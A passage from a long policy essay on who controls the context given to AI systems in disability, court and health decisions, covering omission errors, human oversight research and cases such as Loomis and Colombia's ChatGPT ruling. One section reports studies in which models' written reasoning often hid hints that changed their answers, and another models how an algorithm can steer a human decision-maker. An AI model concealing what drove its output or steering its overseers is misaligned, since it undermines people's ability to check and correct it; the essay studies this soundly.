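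In that study, passages chosen to suit one model also worked less well for other models than human-marked passages did. If a vendor replaces its model, passages chosen for the old one may become much less useful, while the human-marked passages should still work reasonably well. But people had overlooked many useful passages, perhaps because nobody had shown them those passages. Combining human and model selection may work better than relying on either alone. *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports that search software trained on labels from both people and a model found better material than software trained on human labels alone.

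Usefulness to the model is also too narrow a test for a public decision. Under this definition, a passage is useless if the model would have answered correctly without it. The woman's letter might be useless in that sense and still belong in the context, because the official must be able to say that the decision took account of it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that retrieved evidence has purposes besides accuracy, such as showing what an answer is based on.

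Medical researchers face a problem closer to the official's when they screen thousands of abstracts to find studies for a review, because a study they wrongly exclude is much like the missing letter. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* compares models and people on material from 23 reviews. On a test set of 800 abstracts, the best model found every relevant study, while the best human found 77.5 per cent. The models were older, such as GPT-4o, so current models might do better.

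This is probably the best evidence against human selection, but the models did worse on the full search results, which contained nearly 120,000 abstracts. The best combinations of model and prompt found between 75.6 and 100 per cent of the relevant studies, and at most about one in ten of the abstracts they kept was relevant. An agency that used a model this way would rarely miss a relevant letter, but it might give the next model a lot of irrelevant material, and such material lowered accuracy in the question-answering experiment. The problem should be milder for a disability file, where a larger share of the pages is relevant.

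Results also vary considerably between models. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning for Emergency Department Overcrowding*, two open models found 67.5 and 80 per cent of the eligible studies, and the reviewers concluded that neither should exclude studies on its own. They had people settle uncertain cases and disagreements between models. But people working alone also miss studies. *Causes of mortality in humanitarian crises requiring coordinated response*, a plan for another review, cites earlier research in which a single human screener missed about 13 per cent of eligible studies. If an official choosing the context herself missed pages at the same rate, she would leave out roughly one important letter in eight.

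For the disability agency, these findings favour having experts write the guidance and say which documents the context must include, while a model searches the rest of the file and a person checks what it proposes to leave out. They give little support to the idea that decisions would be more accurate if each official assembled the context herself. A proper test would use old claims, with the pages chosen by officials for some, by fixed rules for others and by an agent for the rest, and compare the resulting decisions with those of a panel that had read every file in full. Unless such a test shows that officials' choices lead to fewer mistakes, the case for making them choose the context of every decision has to rest on what they owe the claimant.

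## Whether a human reviewer can catch what the context left out

An AI summary can misstate the physiotherapist's letter, saying that the woman sits comfortably for two hours when the letter says twenty minutes, or it can leave the letter out entirely. An official who doubts the misstatement can check it against the letter, but a summary that omits the letter contains no claim about it for her to doubt. As Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) explain in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, missing information "leaves no output span to inspect", and every sentence of a summary can be true while a decisive fact is absent.

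The view that accuracy and oversight are enough holds only if reviewers can catch a fair share of both mistakes. How many they can catch depends on what information they have besides the summary.

| What went wrong | Where the evidence of it is | Who could find it |
|---|---|---|
| The summary misreports the letter | In the letter | An official who checks the summary against it |
| The model received the letter and left it out | In the context record | A person or program that compares the summary with the context |
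| The software never retrieved the letter | In the woman's file | Somebody who searches the file again |
| The letter never reached the agency | At the physiotherapist's clinic | The woman or the clinic |

### A hypothetical caseload

Imagine 1,000 disability claims, each of which depends on five decisive documents. The figures here are made up. The search software finds each document with probability 0.95, independently of the others, so the chance that the model receives all five is

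0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

About 226 of the 1,000 claims therefore lack at least one decisive document. If officials notice a tenth of these gaps when they read the summaries, they miss about 203.

An agency might have clerks choose the documents instead. But if a clerk finds each one with probability 0.90, the chance of having all five falls to about 0.590, and some 410 claims lack something decisive. Officials would have to notice about half of those gaps to get back to 203. Human selection can therefore increase the number of incomplete claims, and clerks could plausibly miss more than software. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, clinicians rated the AI's summary of a simulated patient record above a colleague's in 25 of 70 cases, and one thing they liked about those summaries was that they did not omit important information. In the other 45 cases, they rated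 the AI's summary no better overall.

The result also depends on the software missing each document independently. If it missed all five together, perhaps because a hospital was not on the network, only 50 claims would have gaps, but those claimants would lose all their decisive evidence.

The tenth is also a guess, and the evidence is mixed. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) tested AI reviewers that could strike wrong entries from a drafted list of answers or add missing ones. They caught 71 to 86 per cent of the planted wrong entries but only 10 to 15 per cent of the omissions. People may do better. In a simulation, 20 doctors edited AI-drafted replies to patients, and 13 to 15 of them failed to deal properly with the planted errors, according to epocrates, so roughly a quarter to a third succeeded. Another paper, discussed below, reports that doctors in a planted-error study caught omissions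 about as often as factual errors. If officials noticed 30 per cent of the gaps, about 158 incomplete claims would remain. But a doctor knows what a good reply should contain, whereas the official has no particular reason to expect a physiotherapist's letter.

### How well people review algorithms

Governments have relied heavily on human review without much evidence that it works. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by automated means, a restriction easily met by having a person approve everything. Fourteen stressed that officials must keep their discretion, which assumes that they use it well. Seven required "meaningful" human input without defining "meaningful", though they usually implied that reviewers can disagree with the system, understand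 it and weigh all the relevant information.

Green then compared these hopes with research on how people behave. London police using live facial recognition judged the computer's matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often departed from the advice of risk-assessment tools, but typically in harmful ways, such as detaining people the tool recommended releasing. He concluded that human oversight gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors shift blame to junior staff.

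Most of this research concerns risk scores and older kinds of automation, and some of it suggests that reviewers can catch errors. Green mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which found that staff overrode many of the tool's errors. Those staff presumably knew things about the families that did not come from the score. The disability official would have such independent knowledge only if she had read some of the file.

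EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the EU's data protection supervisor, adds that people wrongly expect a system to hand unusual cases over to a human. It says software for assessing welfare claims should alert an official when, for example, someone's income records conflict with the income they declared. This would help with contradictions inside the context, but if the physiotherapist's letter never entered the context, the remaining documents may agree, and the software would have nothing to flag. The EDPS also recommends that organisations whose staff rely heavily on a system's suggestions treat the system as if it made the decisions itself. Under that approach, the agency could not treat the official's signature as proof that a person had decided.

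### Whether people and AI do better together

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23. The loss was slightly larger, 0.27, on tasks that, like granting or refusing a claim, involved choosing from fixed options.

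The result depended strongly on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but where the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. In one set of experiments, the AI scored 73 per cent at spotting fake hotel reviews, people 55 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the combination 90 per cent. Vaccaro and her colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

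The people judging birds could see the photograph, whereas the official has only the summary. The meta-analysis is therefore indirect evidence about missing documents. It shows how much trouble people have correcting an AI even when they can see the case themselves.

These experiments ended in mid-2023 and mostly used older kinds of AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023. A newer analysis of 420 papers on generative AI, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), suggests that the problem remains. It found that people with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but did worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked samples of just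 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures may change.

Both analyses offer defenders of oversight some support. If the law requires a person to decide disability claims, the relevant comparison may be between officials with AI and officials without it, and AI helps officials on average. But we can infer little from that average about claimants whose evidence the AI never received.

Trials from 2026 also show people following the AI when it is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, where human help should be most useful. The better of two forms of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the model had answered correctly. The assistance made no clear difference on the 76 the model had got wrong, and people who saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more often than not.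 In experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, described in Futurism's *Just Giving Up*, more than half of participants chose to use ChatGPT, and they tended to accept its answers even when those were wrong.

### Reliance that builds up

Reviewers may also get worse at catching errors as they keep working with an AI system. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (Spatola, 2024), people worked with a chatbot that gave them instructions, answers or both. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) summarises the findings. Help designed for immediate efficiency, especially direct answers, was associated with greater reliance over time. When the system later gave incorrect guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The summary gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it is unclear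 how quickly this happens or how strong the effect is.

A two-page summary is much closer to an answer than to instructions. An official who has read 500 good summaries has good reason to trust the next one, and she gets no signal when a document is missing. Spatola wants agencies to test whether staff can still detect failures after repeated exposure to a system. The disability agency could remove a decisive letter from some old files and see how many officials notice.

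Better software may make people less careful. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a study in which recruiters with a high-quality AI evaluated CVs less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI the researchers had deliberately made imperfect. This complacency matters most where reviewers had been catching many mistakes, and improving the software can still be worthwhile. In the hypothetical caseload, software that found each document with probability 0.98 would leave about 96 claims incomplete even if officials stopped noticing gaps, compared with 203 under the weaker software and more attentive officials.

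### When advice can steer the person who decides

Someone can have the final say and still have little influence over the outcome. Xu and Dean (2023), in *Decision-aid or Controller?*, worked out when an algorithm can lead a human decision-maker, whom they call the judge, to exactly the decision its designer wants. The algorithm knows a set of facts x about a person and sends the judge a recommendation n between 0 and 1. The judge uses only some of the facts, x′, and combines them with the recommendation to reach a decision g(n, x′). If the designer wants the decision to be f(x), the algorithm fully controls the judge in that case if and only if

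there is some n for which g(n, x′) = f(x)

The algorithm can produce the decision the designer wants only if some recommendation would lead this judge to make it on those facts. If changing the recommendation can move the judge to every point on the scale, the algorithm can produce any decision.

Their simplest example is a loan manager who is too pessimistic about good borrowers. If an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying and the algorithm reports 0.8, the manager acts as though the chance were 0.67. If it reports 0.94, he acts as though the chance were 0.8. He is using his own judgement, but the algorithm has already adjusted for it. Xu and Dean show that, under fairly general conditions, an algorithm can learn such habits from the manager's past decisions, even if it reported its true estimates in all its earlier recommendations.

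In this example, steering corrects the manager's mistake, but a designer could use the same method to refuse more loans. The result is also a theoretical limit. It assumes that the algorithm has access to the ideal decision, that the judge's behaviour contains no random variation, and that the judge has no private information. The last assumption is unrealistic for a judge, who meets the defendant and hears the lawyers, but fairly accurate for an official who knows only what is in the summary about the woman.

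A judge who realises what the algorithm is doing can resist. Xu and Dean show that if both sides respond strategically, the algorithm reveals only a range that contains its ideal decision. The judge escapes full control but gets vaguer advice. The disability agency's software presumably isn't designed to manipulate anyone, and a missing letter is usually an accident. The model still helps explain why a right to reject the AI's advice gives an official less independence than it seems to, because she also needs information that the AI did not supply.

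### Asking the model for its reasons

If the official asks the model what its summary relied on, the answer may be incomplete even about the documents the model did receive. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned it. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent. In the other cases, a reader of the reasoning would not have learned why the answer had changed.

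Both models are now old, and a later result is more encouraging. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2025 that when a hint was complicated enough that the model had to work through it in writing, the reasoning almost always revealed it. A stated explanation may therefore be a good guide to difficult calculations but a poor one to simple influences, which are everywhere in a disability file. If an old form describes the woman's injury as "mild", the word can sway the model without any written steps, and the model may then justify its summary by citing a scan.

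An honest explanation doesn't guarantee careful review. Spatola cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduced over-reliance only under certain conditions, especially when following the explanation was easier than doing the task and people had a reason to scrutinise the result. To find out whether the word "mild" mattered, an official would do better to have someone remove it from the recorded context and rerun the summary.

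### What better review could achieve

Defenders of oversight can accept most of this evidence and reply that agencies should have someone search the file independently, without seeing what the software found, instead of asking officials to find omissions by reading summaries. If the software misses a document with probability 0.05 and a clerk with probability 0.10, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss it with probability 0.005. The number of incomplete claims in the hypothetical caseload then falls from 226 to about 25. Real searches tend to miss the same documents, since a badly labelled letter is hard for anyone to find. If the clerk missed half of the documents that the software had missed, about 119 claims would remain incomplete, which is still only about half the original number.

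Software can help find some omissions. *OmitEHR* (2026) describes a tool that searches a patient's record for information that an AI-written hospital summary left out. Two clinicians reviewed its ten strongest suggestions for each of 25 summaries. At least one clinician judged 141 of the 250 suggestions to be meaningful omissions, and both agreed on 71. For 24 of the 25 summaries, the tool found at least one omission that both confirmed. The clinicians' disagreements show that people differ about what a summary should contain, but unlike the disability official, the clinicians had specific suggestions to judge.

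A second reader is less useful if she reads the same two pages. If each official independently noticed a tenth of the gaps, the second would reduce the number of incomplete claims only from 203 to 183. An AI second reader has similar problems, even with access to the source material. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave AI judges the full transcript of a medical consultation and a note that was either accurate or contained one planted error. They measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight versions of the judge, the result was between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was an omission. Gemini 3.1 Pro did somewhat better on omissions, at 0.68 in its better configuration.

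Rewording the question or having the judges vote did not solve the problem. Having the model list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped more. One version of this method flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7 per cent of the accurate ones, while another flagged 36.9 per cent and 6.2 per cent respectively. Both versions still missed most of the notes with omissions, but the approach could be adapted for people. The official could take every clinician named in the file and check whether the context includes a letter from them, instead of asking whether anything is missing. The surgeon's mention of a referral would then lead her to look for a letter from the physiotherapist.

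Auditing a sample of claims could reveal patterns that no single review would. Suppose a supervisor takes 100 of the 1,000 claims at random and reads each file in full. She should find about 23 with a decisive document missing, from which she could estimate that the true rate is between roughly 14 and 31 per cent. The audit corrects only the claims she reads, but if most of the missing documents turn out to be physiotherapists' letters, the agency can change its retrieval rule and search the other 900 files again. This is closer to Green's recommendation that agencies justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and get public approval before they use it.

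Reviewers could also form a view before they see the AI's. An official might read the main medical reports and write down a provisional decision before opening the summary. This should make her less likely to accept the summary's framing, though it would not help if the reports she read came from the same faulty search. It also takes up much of the time the summary was meant to save, so an agency might require it only for refusals or for a random share of claims. *AutoAnalysis* provides tentative evidence for a related approach. Human-AI combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro and colleagues warn that other features of those experiments might explain the difference.

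People may check AI output more carefully when they know someone will review their checking. In a summary of six experiments with more than 1,300 participants, published by SERVSIG, researchers report that complacency about AI-generated content came mainly from a lack of accountability for monitoring it, not from overconfidence in AI or a lack of skill. If this holds for benefits officials, random audits would have the second advantage of giving them a reason to check every summary carefully, since they wouldn't know which ones a supervisor would compare with the file. But it would be unfair to discipline an official for missing the letter if she had only ten minutes and no access to the file.

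Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, suggest a more thorough change. They distinguish between a person who can only stop a system, one who acts once at the end, and one who exchanges questions and answers with it throughout. An official who decides after reading a finished summary is the second kind. Under the third arrangement, the system might prompt her to decide whether it should look for a report on the physiotherapy the surgeon had mentioned. Chiodo and colleagues think this arrangement has the most potential for safety and makes the process easier to explain, but their argument is theoretical and they warn that it also makes responsibility harder to assign. If the official told the system not to look and the claim failed, she would have had some control over the context, but she would also share the blame for the missing letter.

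## Court decisions

If the woman with the back injury lost her appeals within the agency, she could challenge the refusal in a US federal court, where a judge would decide the case on the record of the agency's proceedings. That record should include her whole file, so her lawyer could point to the physiotherapist's letter. If the letter had never reached the agency, the judge could not request a copy from the clinic, but could in some circumstances send the case back for officials to consider it.

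Courts limit what a decision may rest on more strictly than most public bodies do, and the limits are much older than AI. In *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), the US Supreme Court set aside a death sentence because the judge had relied partly on information that the defence never saw. The American Bar Association's model code for judges bars them from communicating privately about a pending case and from investigating the facts themselves, including online. A judge may ask an outside expert about the law, but only after telling the parties and giving them a chance to respond. She may consult her own staff if she tries to avoid receiving facts outside the record. An AI search tool is hard to classify under these rules because a judge uses it as she would use a clerk, but it can bring in outside facts.

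Judges have to give reasons, which an appeal court can examine. People already control much of the context of a judge's reasoning, mostly the parties, who file documents and object to each other's. This makes courts the strongest candidate for requiring human control over an AI system's context too. But because most of that control belongs to the parties, a judge who personally picked the material for an AI system could still be breaking the rules.

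### A score the defendant could partly check

Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the court received a report that gave him high scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. The report included a warning against using the scores to decide whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The judge cited them anyway, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history on supervision, when he ruled out probation. The sentences included six years of confinement.

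Loomis appealed, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), dealt largely with how much of the score he could check. The report listed 21 questions and their answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could have corrected any wrong answers. He could not learn how the program weighted the answers because its developer, Northpointe, treated this as a trade secret. His expert testified that the sentencing court did not know which population the program had compared him with.

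The court held that Loomis had received due process. He and the judge had the same copy of the report, and he could argue that other information made the scores misleading. The judge had said he would have passed the same sentence without the scores. But the court ruled that a score may not be the determining factor in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. It also required reports to carry warnings, including that the weights are secret, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that some studies had raised the question of whether it overstates the risk posed by minority offenders. Justice Abrahamson, in *State v. Eric L. Loomis*, agreed with the result but wrote separately that a judge who considers such a tool must set out meaningful reasoning on the record. A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *State v. Loomis* (2017), doubted that the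 warnings would make judges more sceptical, since judges are poorly placed to evaluate the tools themselves.

Loomis could check much of what went into the program but not what the program did with it. A record of a language model's context would put someone in a similar position. The ruling offers less support for AI systems that gather their own material, because the court relied on the inputs being a short list of facts that Loomis knew about himself. Even then, the court said only that he could verify the inputs to the extent that the score rested on his answers and public data. If an agent had searched the web for information about him, he would have needed a list of what it found before he could correct any errors.

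### Questions that went outside the file

In January 2023, a Colombian judge heard an appeal about a boy with autism whose health insurer would not exempt him from charges for his therapy. The judge ruled for the boy, citing the constitution and an earlier case with similar facts. He then asked ChatGPT 3.5 four questions, including whether an autistic child was exempt from such charges and whether courts should grant these claims. He copied the questions and answers into his judgment.

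In *Sentencia T-323 de 2024*, Colombia's Constitutional Court found that ChatGPT had not replaced the judge, because he had reached his decision before consulting it. The court heard his testimony and relied on the order of the judgment, in which the legal analysis came first. That order is weak evidence of when he decided, since it shows only how he presented his reasoning. A timestamped record of his queries would have been better evidence.

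In March 2024, the reporting judge's office put the questions to ChatGPT again. ChatGPT had originally answered the question about the charges with a plain yes, citing Law 1753 of 2015. When the office repeated that question word for word, ChatGPT replied that exemptions might vary by country. When the office added that a Colombian judge was asking, ChatGPT discussed Colombian law but said that an exemption could depend on the type of disability and the family's finances. The constitutional court concluded that the answers changed over time and with the context. The first judge had said that he checked ChatGPT's answers, but the court based the boy's exemption on two other laws and a decree.

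The first judge had given ChatGPT very little context, which protected the boy's privacy. According to the Corte Constitucional, Colombian law forbids judges from entering private case data into a privately owned AI system. The rule is sensible, but because of it ChatGPT answered a general question rather than one about this child. The court encouraged the judiciary to develop its own system, which could receive case files safely.

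The court allowed judges to use AI for administration and for correcting or summarising text, but not for interpreting facts or evidence, giving reasons or reaching a decision. This distinction is hard to apply in practice, because anyone who summarises a witness statement has to decide which parts matter. The court also held that a judge who conceals the use of AI compromises the parties' right to contest the material behind the decision. It found that the first judge had not fully met his duties of transparency and responsibility, even though he had printed the whole exchange. In the court's view, a judge must also understand the tool and trace the claims in its output to their sources.

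Printing the exchange in the judgment did little to help the insurer, because by then it was too late to reply before the judge decided. Colombian judges, unlike most American ones, can order evidence on their own initiative, but the parties still have a right to contest it. The right to reply therefore seems more fundamental than the ban on judges searching for evidence themselves.

The ruling is also relevant to who is responsible for mistakes. Losano (2026), in *La inteligencia artificial y el derecho fundamental al juez natural*, asks whether responsibility should fall on the judge who signs an AI-drafted judgment or on whoever created the program. The constitutional court placed the duty to verify on the judge and said that ChatGPT, which is not a person, cannot be a co-author. The Consejo Superior de la Judicatura then sent the ruling to judicial staff throughout the country in *Circular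 PCSJC24-37* (2024).

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers found serious errors in them. In letters to Senator Chuck Grassley that October, both said their staff had used AI. An intern for Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had used ChatGPT, without permission, to research an opinion in a securities lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. The opinion contained invented quotations and misstated the outcomes of earlier cases.

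In Mississippi, a clerk to Judge Henry Wingate used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft an order that paused a state law against diversity programmes in public education. Wingate said the clerk used it only to compile public information from the case docket. But the order named people who were not parties and cited testimony that was not in the record. Although the clerk had apparently meant to summarise only the case file, outside or invented material got into the order.

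Both judges said that a draft had gone out by mistake before the usual review, so defenders of oversight can fairly argue that these cases show what happens without it. Ordinary checks would probably have caught the invented quotations, since a clerk can look up a case in minutes. They would be less likely to catch a true fact taken from a website, because it looks like any other fact in the order. The losing side would still have had no chance to answer it.

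Parties to a case make similar mistakes, but these are easier to catch because the opponent has good reason to check a party's argument, while normally nobody else sees a judge's search results. In the First-tier Tribunal's *Gary Elden v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2026), a British judge refused to strike out a tax appeal but criticised how it had been handled. According to the law firm CMS, the taxpayer's written argument relied on AI-generated summaries of five cases that nobody had properly checked. El Cronista reports that Colombia's Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer in 2026 for filing fictitious legal material generated by AI.

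### Summarising a closed file

In August 2025, a British tax judge, Christopher McNall, ended a ruling by explaining how he had used AI to produce it. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* described the ruling as apparently the first published decision of its kind in the UK. The First-tier Tribunal case, *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), concerned 11 tax appeals worth about £15 million. McNall had to decide which documents the tax authority, HMRC, should give the taxpayers.

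The judge had five written submissions with their enclosures and held no hearing. He used AI mainly to summarise the documents, treated the summaries as a first draft and satisfied himself that they were accurate. He did not use it for legal research, and he wrote that the weighing of the arguments was "entirely mine". He thought the case suited this approach because he had heard no evidence and did not have to judge anyone's honesty. Guidance from senior judges required him to use a private version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat so that the documents would not become public.

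This is about the safest use of AI a judge could make. Each side knew its own arguments and could check whether the ruling answered them. If a summary had omitted an important point, the side that made it would probably have noticed and could have asked for permission to appeal. Still, McNall could rule out omissions only by reading the submissions themselves, which is feasible with five submissions but much harder with 5,000 pages of evidence. The ruling does not reproduce the summaries or his instructions to the software, so the parties had to rely on his word that he had checked the summaries.

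The dispute itself was about an incomplete file. HMRC had disclosed 417 documents after reviewing nine boxes of papers, but the taxpayers held eight documents from 2002 that were not on its list. Because HMRC's search had been inadequate, McNall thought it might have some of the relevant letters without realising it, and he ordered another search. No summary of the disclosed documents could have revealed the missing ones, which the taxpayers could identify because they had kept copies.

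The table compares McNall's use with what happens when an AI system searches beyond the file.

| | Summarising the case file | Searching for law | Searching for facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| What enters the context | Documents the parties filed or received | Statutes, cases and commentary that neither side may have cited | Anything online about the people or events |
| What can go wrong | The summary drops or distorts a point | The authority is invented, or is real but nobody has argued about it | An untested claim affects the decision |
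| How the parties can reply | They compare the ruling with their own papers | They respond, if the judge shares the results before deciding | They often can't, because they don't know about the search |

Judicial guidance makes a similar distinction. The British guidance lists summarising as a potentially useful task but advises against AI research that produces new information a judge cannot verify independently. Interim guidance for US federal courts, issued in July 2025, cautions against delegating decisions to AI and suggests that judges consider whether to disclose its use. California gave its courts until December 2025 to ban generative AI or adopt a policy on it. Under a separate standard, judges there should consider disclosure when they use AI to create content for the public. A California judge could therefore probably read an AI summary and write her own ruling without disclosing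 that she had used AI. The EU's AI Act treats systems that help judicial authorities research and interpret facts and law as high-risk, but the duties for these systems are among those postponed to December 2027.

Disclosure after the ruling, as in *Evans*, is enough when the parties have already seen everything in the AI tool's context, but not when the tool searches for new material. If it finds a case that neither side cited, the judge could send it to both and give them a week to comment, much as the American model code requires when a judge consults an outside expert. This would slow the case down, so judges would have a reason to search only when the parties' research looked inadequate.

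### Models set beside judges

Supporters of AI judging can point to the results of *Judge AI* (2025), in which Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Other researchers had earlier given the same appeal to 31 US federal judges. Its four versions varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed or conflicted with precedent. A judge who follows the law should respond to the precedent and ignore how sympathetic the defendant is.

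GPT-4o followed precedent and was mostly unmoved by sympathy, as law students had been in the same experiment. Sympathy influenced the human judges, while precedent had little detectable effect on them. Posner and Saran tried to prompt GPT-4o to behave more like the judges, with little success.

Their later paper, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), gave GPT-5 a car accident case that 61 federal judges had decided in another experiment. The task was to work out which state's law applied. Versions of the case differed in the legally correct answer, in whether the governing doctrine was a firm rule or a flexible standard, and in which party attracted sympathy. GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, and the judges did so 52 per cent of the time. This is a harder test than Volokh's contest because the researchers scored results on legal correctness rather than persuasiveness.

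The judges gave the expected answer in 52 per cent of cases, but they were not necessarily wrong in the rest. A flexible standard leaves room for judgement, and a judge may depart from the expected answer because she thinks it unjust. Posner and Saran describe GPT as a formalist, and lawyers have long disagreed about whether formalism is a virtue. Still, a litigant with the law on her side would have some reason to prefer GPT-5.

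In both experiments, however, people had written the case file. The facts were settled and the relevant law was in the materials, so the results show how well a model applies law it is given, but not how well it would find the law or notice a missing document. The results may even strengthen the case for controlling the context. If a model follows the precedents in front of it as faithfully as GPT-4o did, whoever selects them greatly influences the outcome. A bad selection has less effect on a human judge who follows precedent only loosely.

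Some people think judging involves more than reaching correct results, so even perfect scores would not satisfy them. They believe a text can read like a judgment without anyone having judged. A judge who hears a witness hesitate can ask another question, and the answer may change what she asks next. Her written reasons are also supposed to be the reasons she decided as she did, while a model's explanation may not describe the actual basis for its output.

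The argument about witnesses is persuasive for trials but hardly applies to a dispute like *Evans*, which McNall decided from written material. The argument about reasons also has a weakness. Human judges may decide first and find their reasons afterwards, and the *Morgan* litigation suggests that they cannot be questioned about it. An affected person can still insist that a judge consider both sides' arguments before deciding and answer the important ones in writing. An AI system could help with that if both sides knew what it had received, but it would be a poor substitute if it relied on material that neither side had seen.

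### Liberty and routine rulings

The four questions for comparing domains have different answers for different kinds of court decision.

| | Sentencing and bail | Routine procedural rulings |
|---|---|---|
| Does law limit the material? | Only loosely, but the defendant must be able to answer it | Usually to what the parties have submitted |
| Does the judge owe reasons? | Yes | Yes, though often brief ones |
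| Do outcomes show whether the decision was right? | Partly for bail, hardly at all for sentencing | Rarely |
| Can anyone undo a mistake? | Not the time spent in custody | Usually |

The law only loosely limits the information a judge may consider when someone's liberty is at stake. The Wisconsin Supreme Court has noted that the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. In US federal courts, they also do not restrict what a judge may hear about bail. A defendant's main protection is the chance to see the information and answer it. An AI system that added undisclosed material would remove that protection, and no exclusion rule would keep the material out.

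Outcomes are of limited use in judging whether a court decision was right. For bail decisions, they can be checked only for defendants who were released, as in the New York research. Sentencing is harder to assess, because preventing further crime is only one of its purposes. A man who never reoffends may have received too long a sentence or the one he deserved. With so little feedback, it would be very hard to show that an AI system was accurate enough to make the defendant's reply unnecessary.

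In sentencing and bail decisions, the AI's context should contain only material that the defence has seen, and both sides should receive any AI summary before the hearing. A defendant could then point out, for example, that the summary mentions his 12 arrests but not the letter from his employer. Rules and the parties can select the documents for the judge, but she should read the important ones herself, because she has to weigh them and explain the result. Bail hearings are often very short, which makes a summary tempting but leaves the defence little time to correct it. If a court can't give the defence enough time, it should probably not use a summary.

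McNall's approach seems adequate for a routine ruling on a deadline or a list of documents. The judge would keep to the submissions, check the summaries against them and disclose the use of AI. A court could also save the summaries and audit a sample of them.

A ruling's name is a poor guide to its importance, though. In *Elden*, HMRC wanted the tribunal to strike out the appeal because of late documents and other procedural failures. If it had succeeded, the taxpayer would have lost his appeal without a hearing on the tax he owed. An application that can end a case deserves the stricter treatment, in which the parties see the summary and can correct it before the judge decides.

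## Health decisions

Long before the woman with the back injury claimed disability insurance, AI could have affected her health care. A doctor might have used it to diagnose her injury. A clinic's chat service might have triaged her by telling her whether she needed an appointment or could manage at home. Her health insurer might have used it to decide whether to pay for physiotherapy.

The doctor and the patient both want the right diagnosis, and the patient's later health may show whether they got it. The clinic wants her to be safe but is short of appointments. The insurer saves money when it refuses to pay, and it may never learn how the refusal affected her back. A rule about who controls the AI's context could therefore work for one of these decisions and fail for another.

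### An AI that asks its own questions

In the early trials, people prepared the context. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Their median score was 76 per cent, against 74 per cent for the others. The difference could easily be chance, though the results do not rule out a modest benefit. GPT-4 working alone scored 92 per cent. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review, notes that the trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 percentage points in another trial, in which 92 doctors made decisions about managing patients' care.

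The clinicians who wrote the cases deserve some credit for GPT-4's 92 per cent, because they had already reduced each patient to a short account of the history, examination and test results. Goh and colleagues warn that the trial did not test interviewing patients or collecting data, the parts of a doctor's work that determine the context.

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a study by Microsoft researchers, turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into step-by-step diagnostic exercises. The AI started with two or three sentences about the patient and could then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A second model held the full case file and disclosed a finding only when the AI specifically requested it. If the AI ordered a test that the original doctors had never done, the second model generated a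 plausible result, so that a missing result would not reveal that the AI was on the wrong track. A third model marked the final diagnosis against criteria that doctors had written.

Twenty-one British and American doctors, with a median of 12 years' experience, used the same system on the 56 most recent cases.

| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
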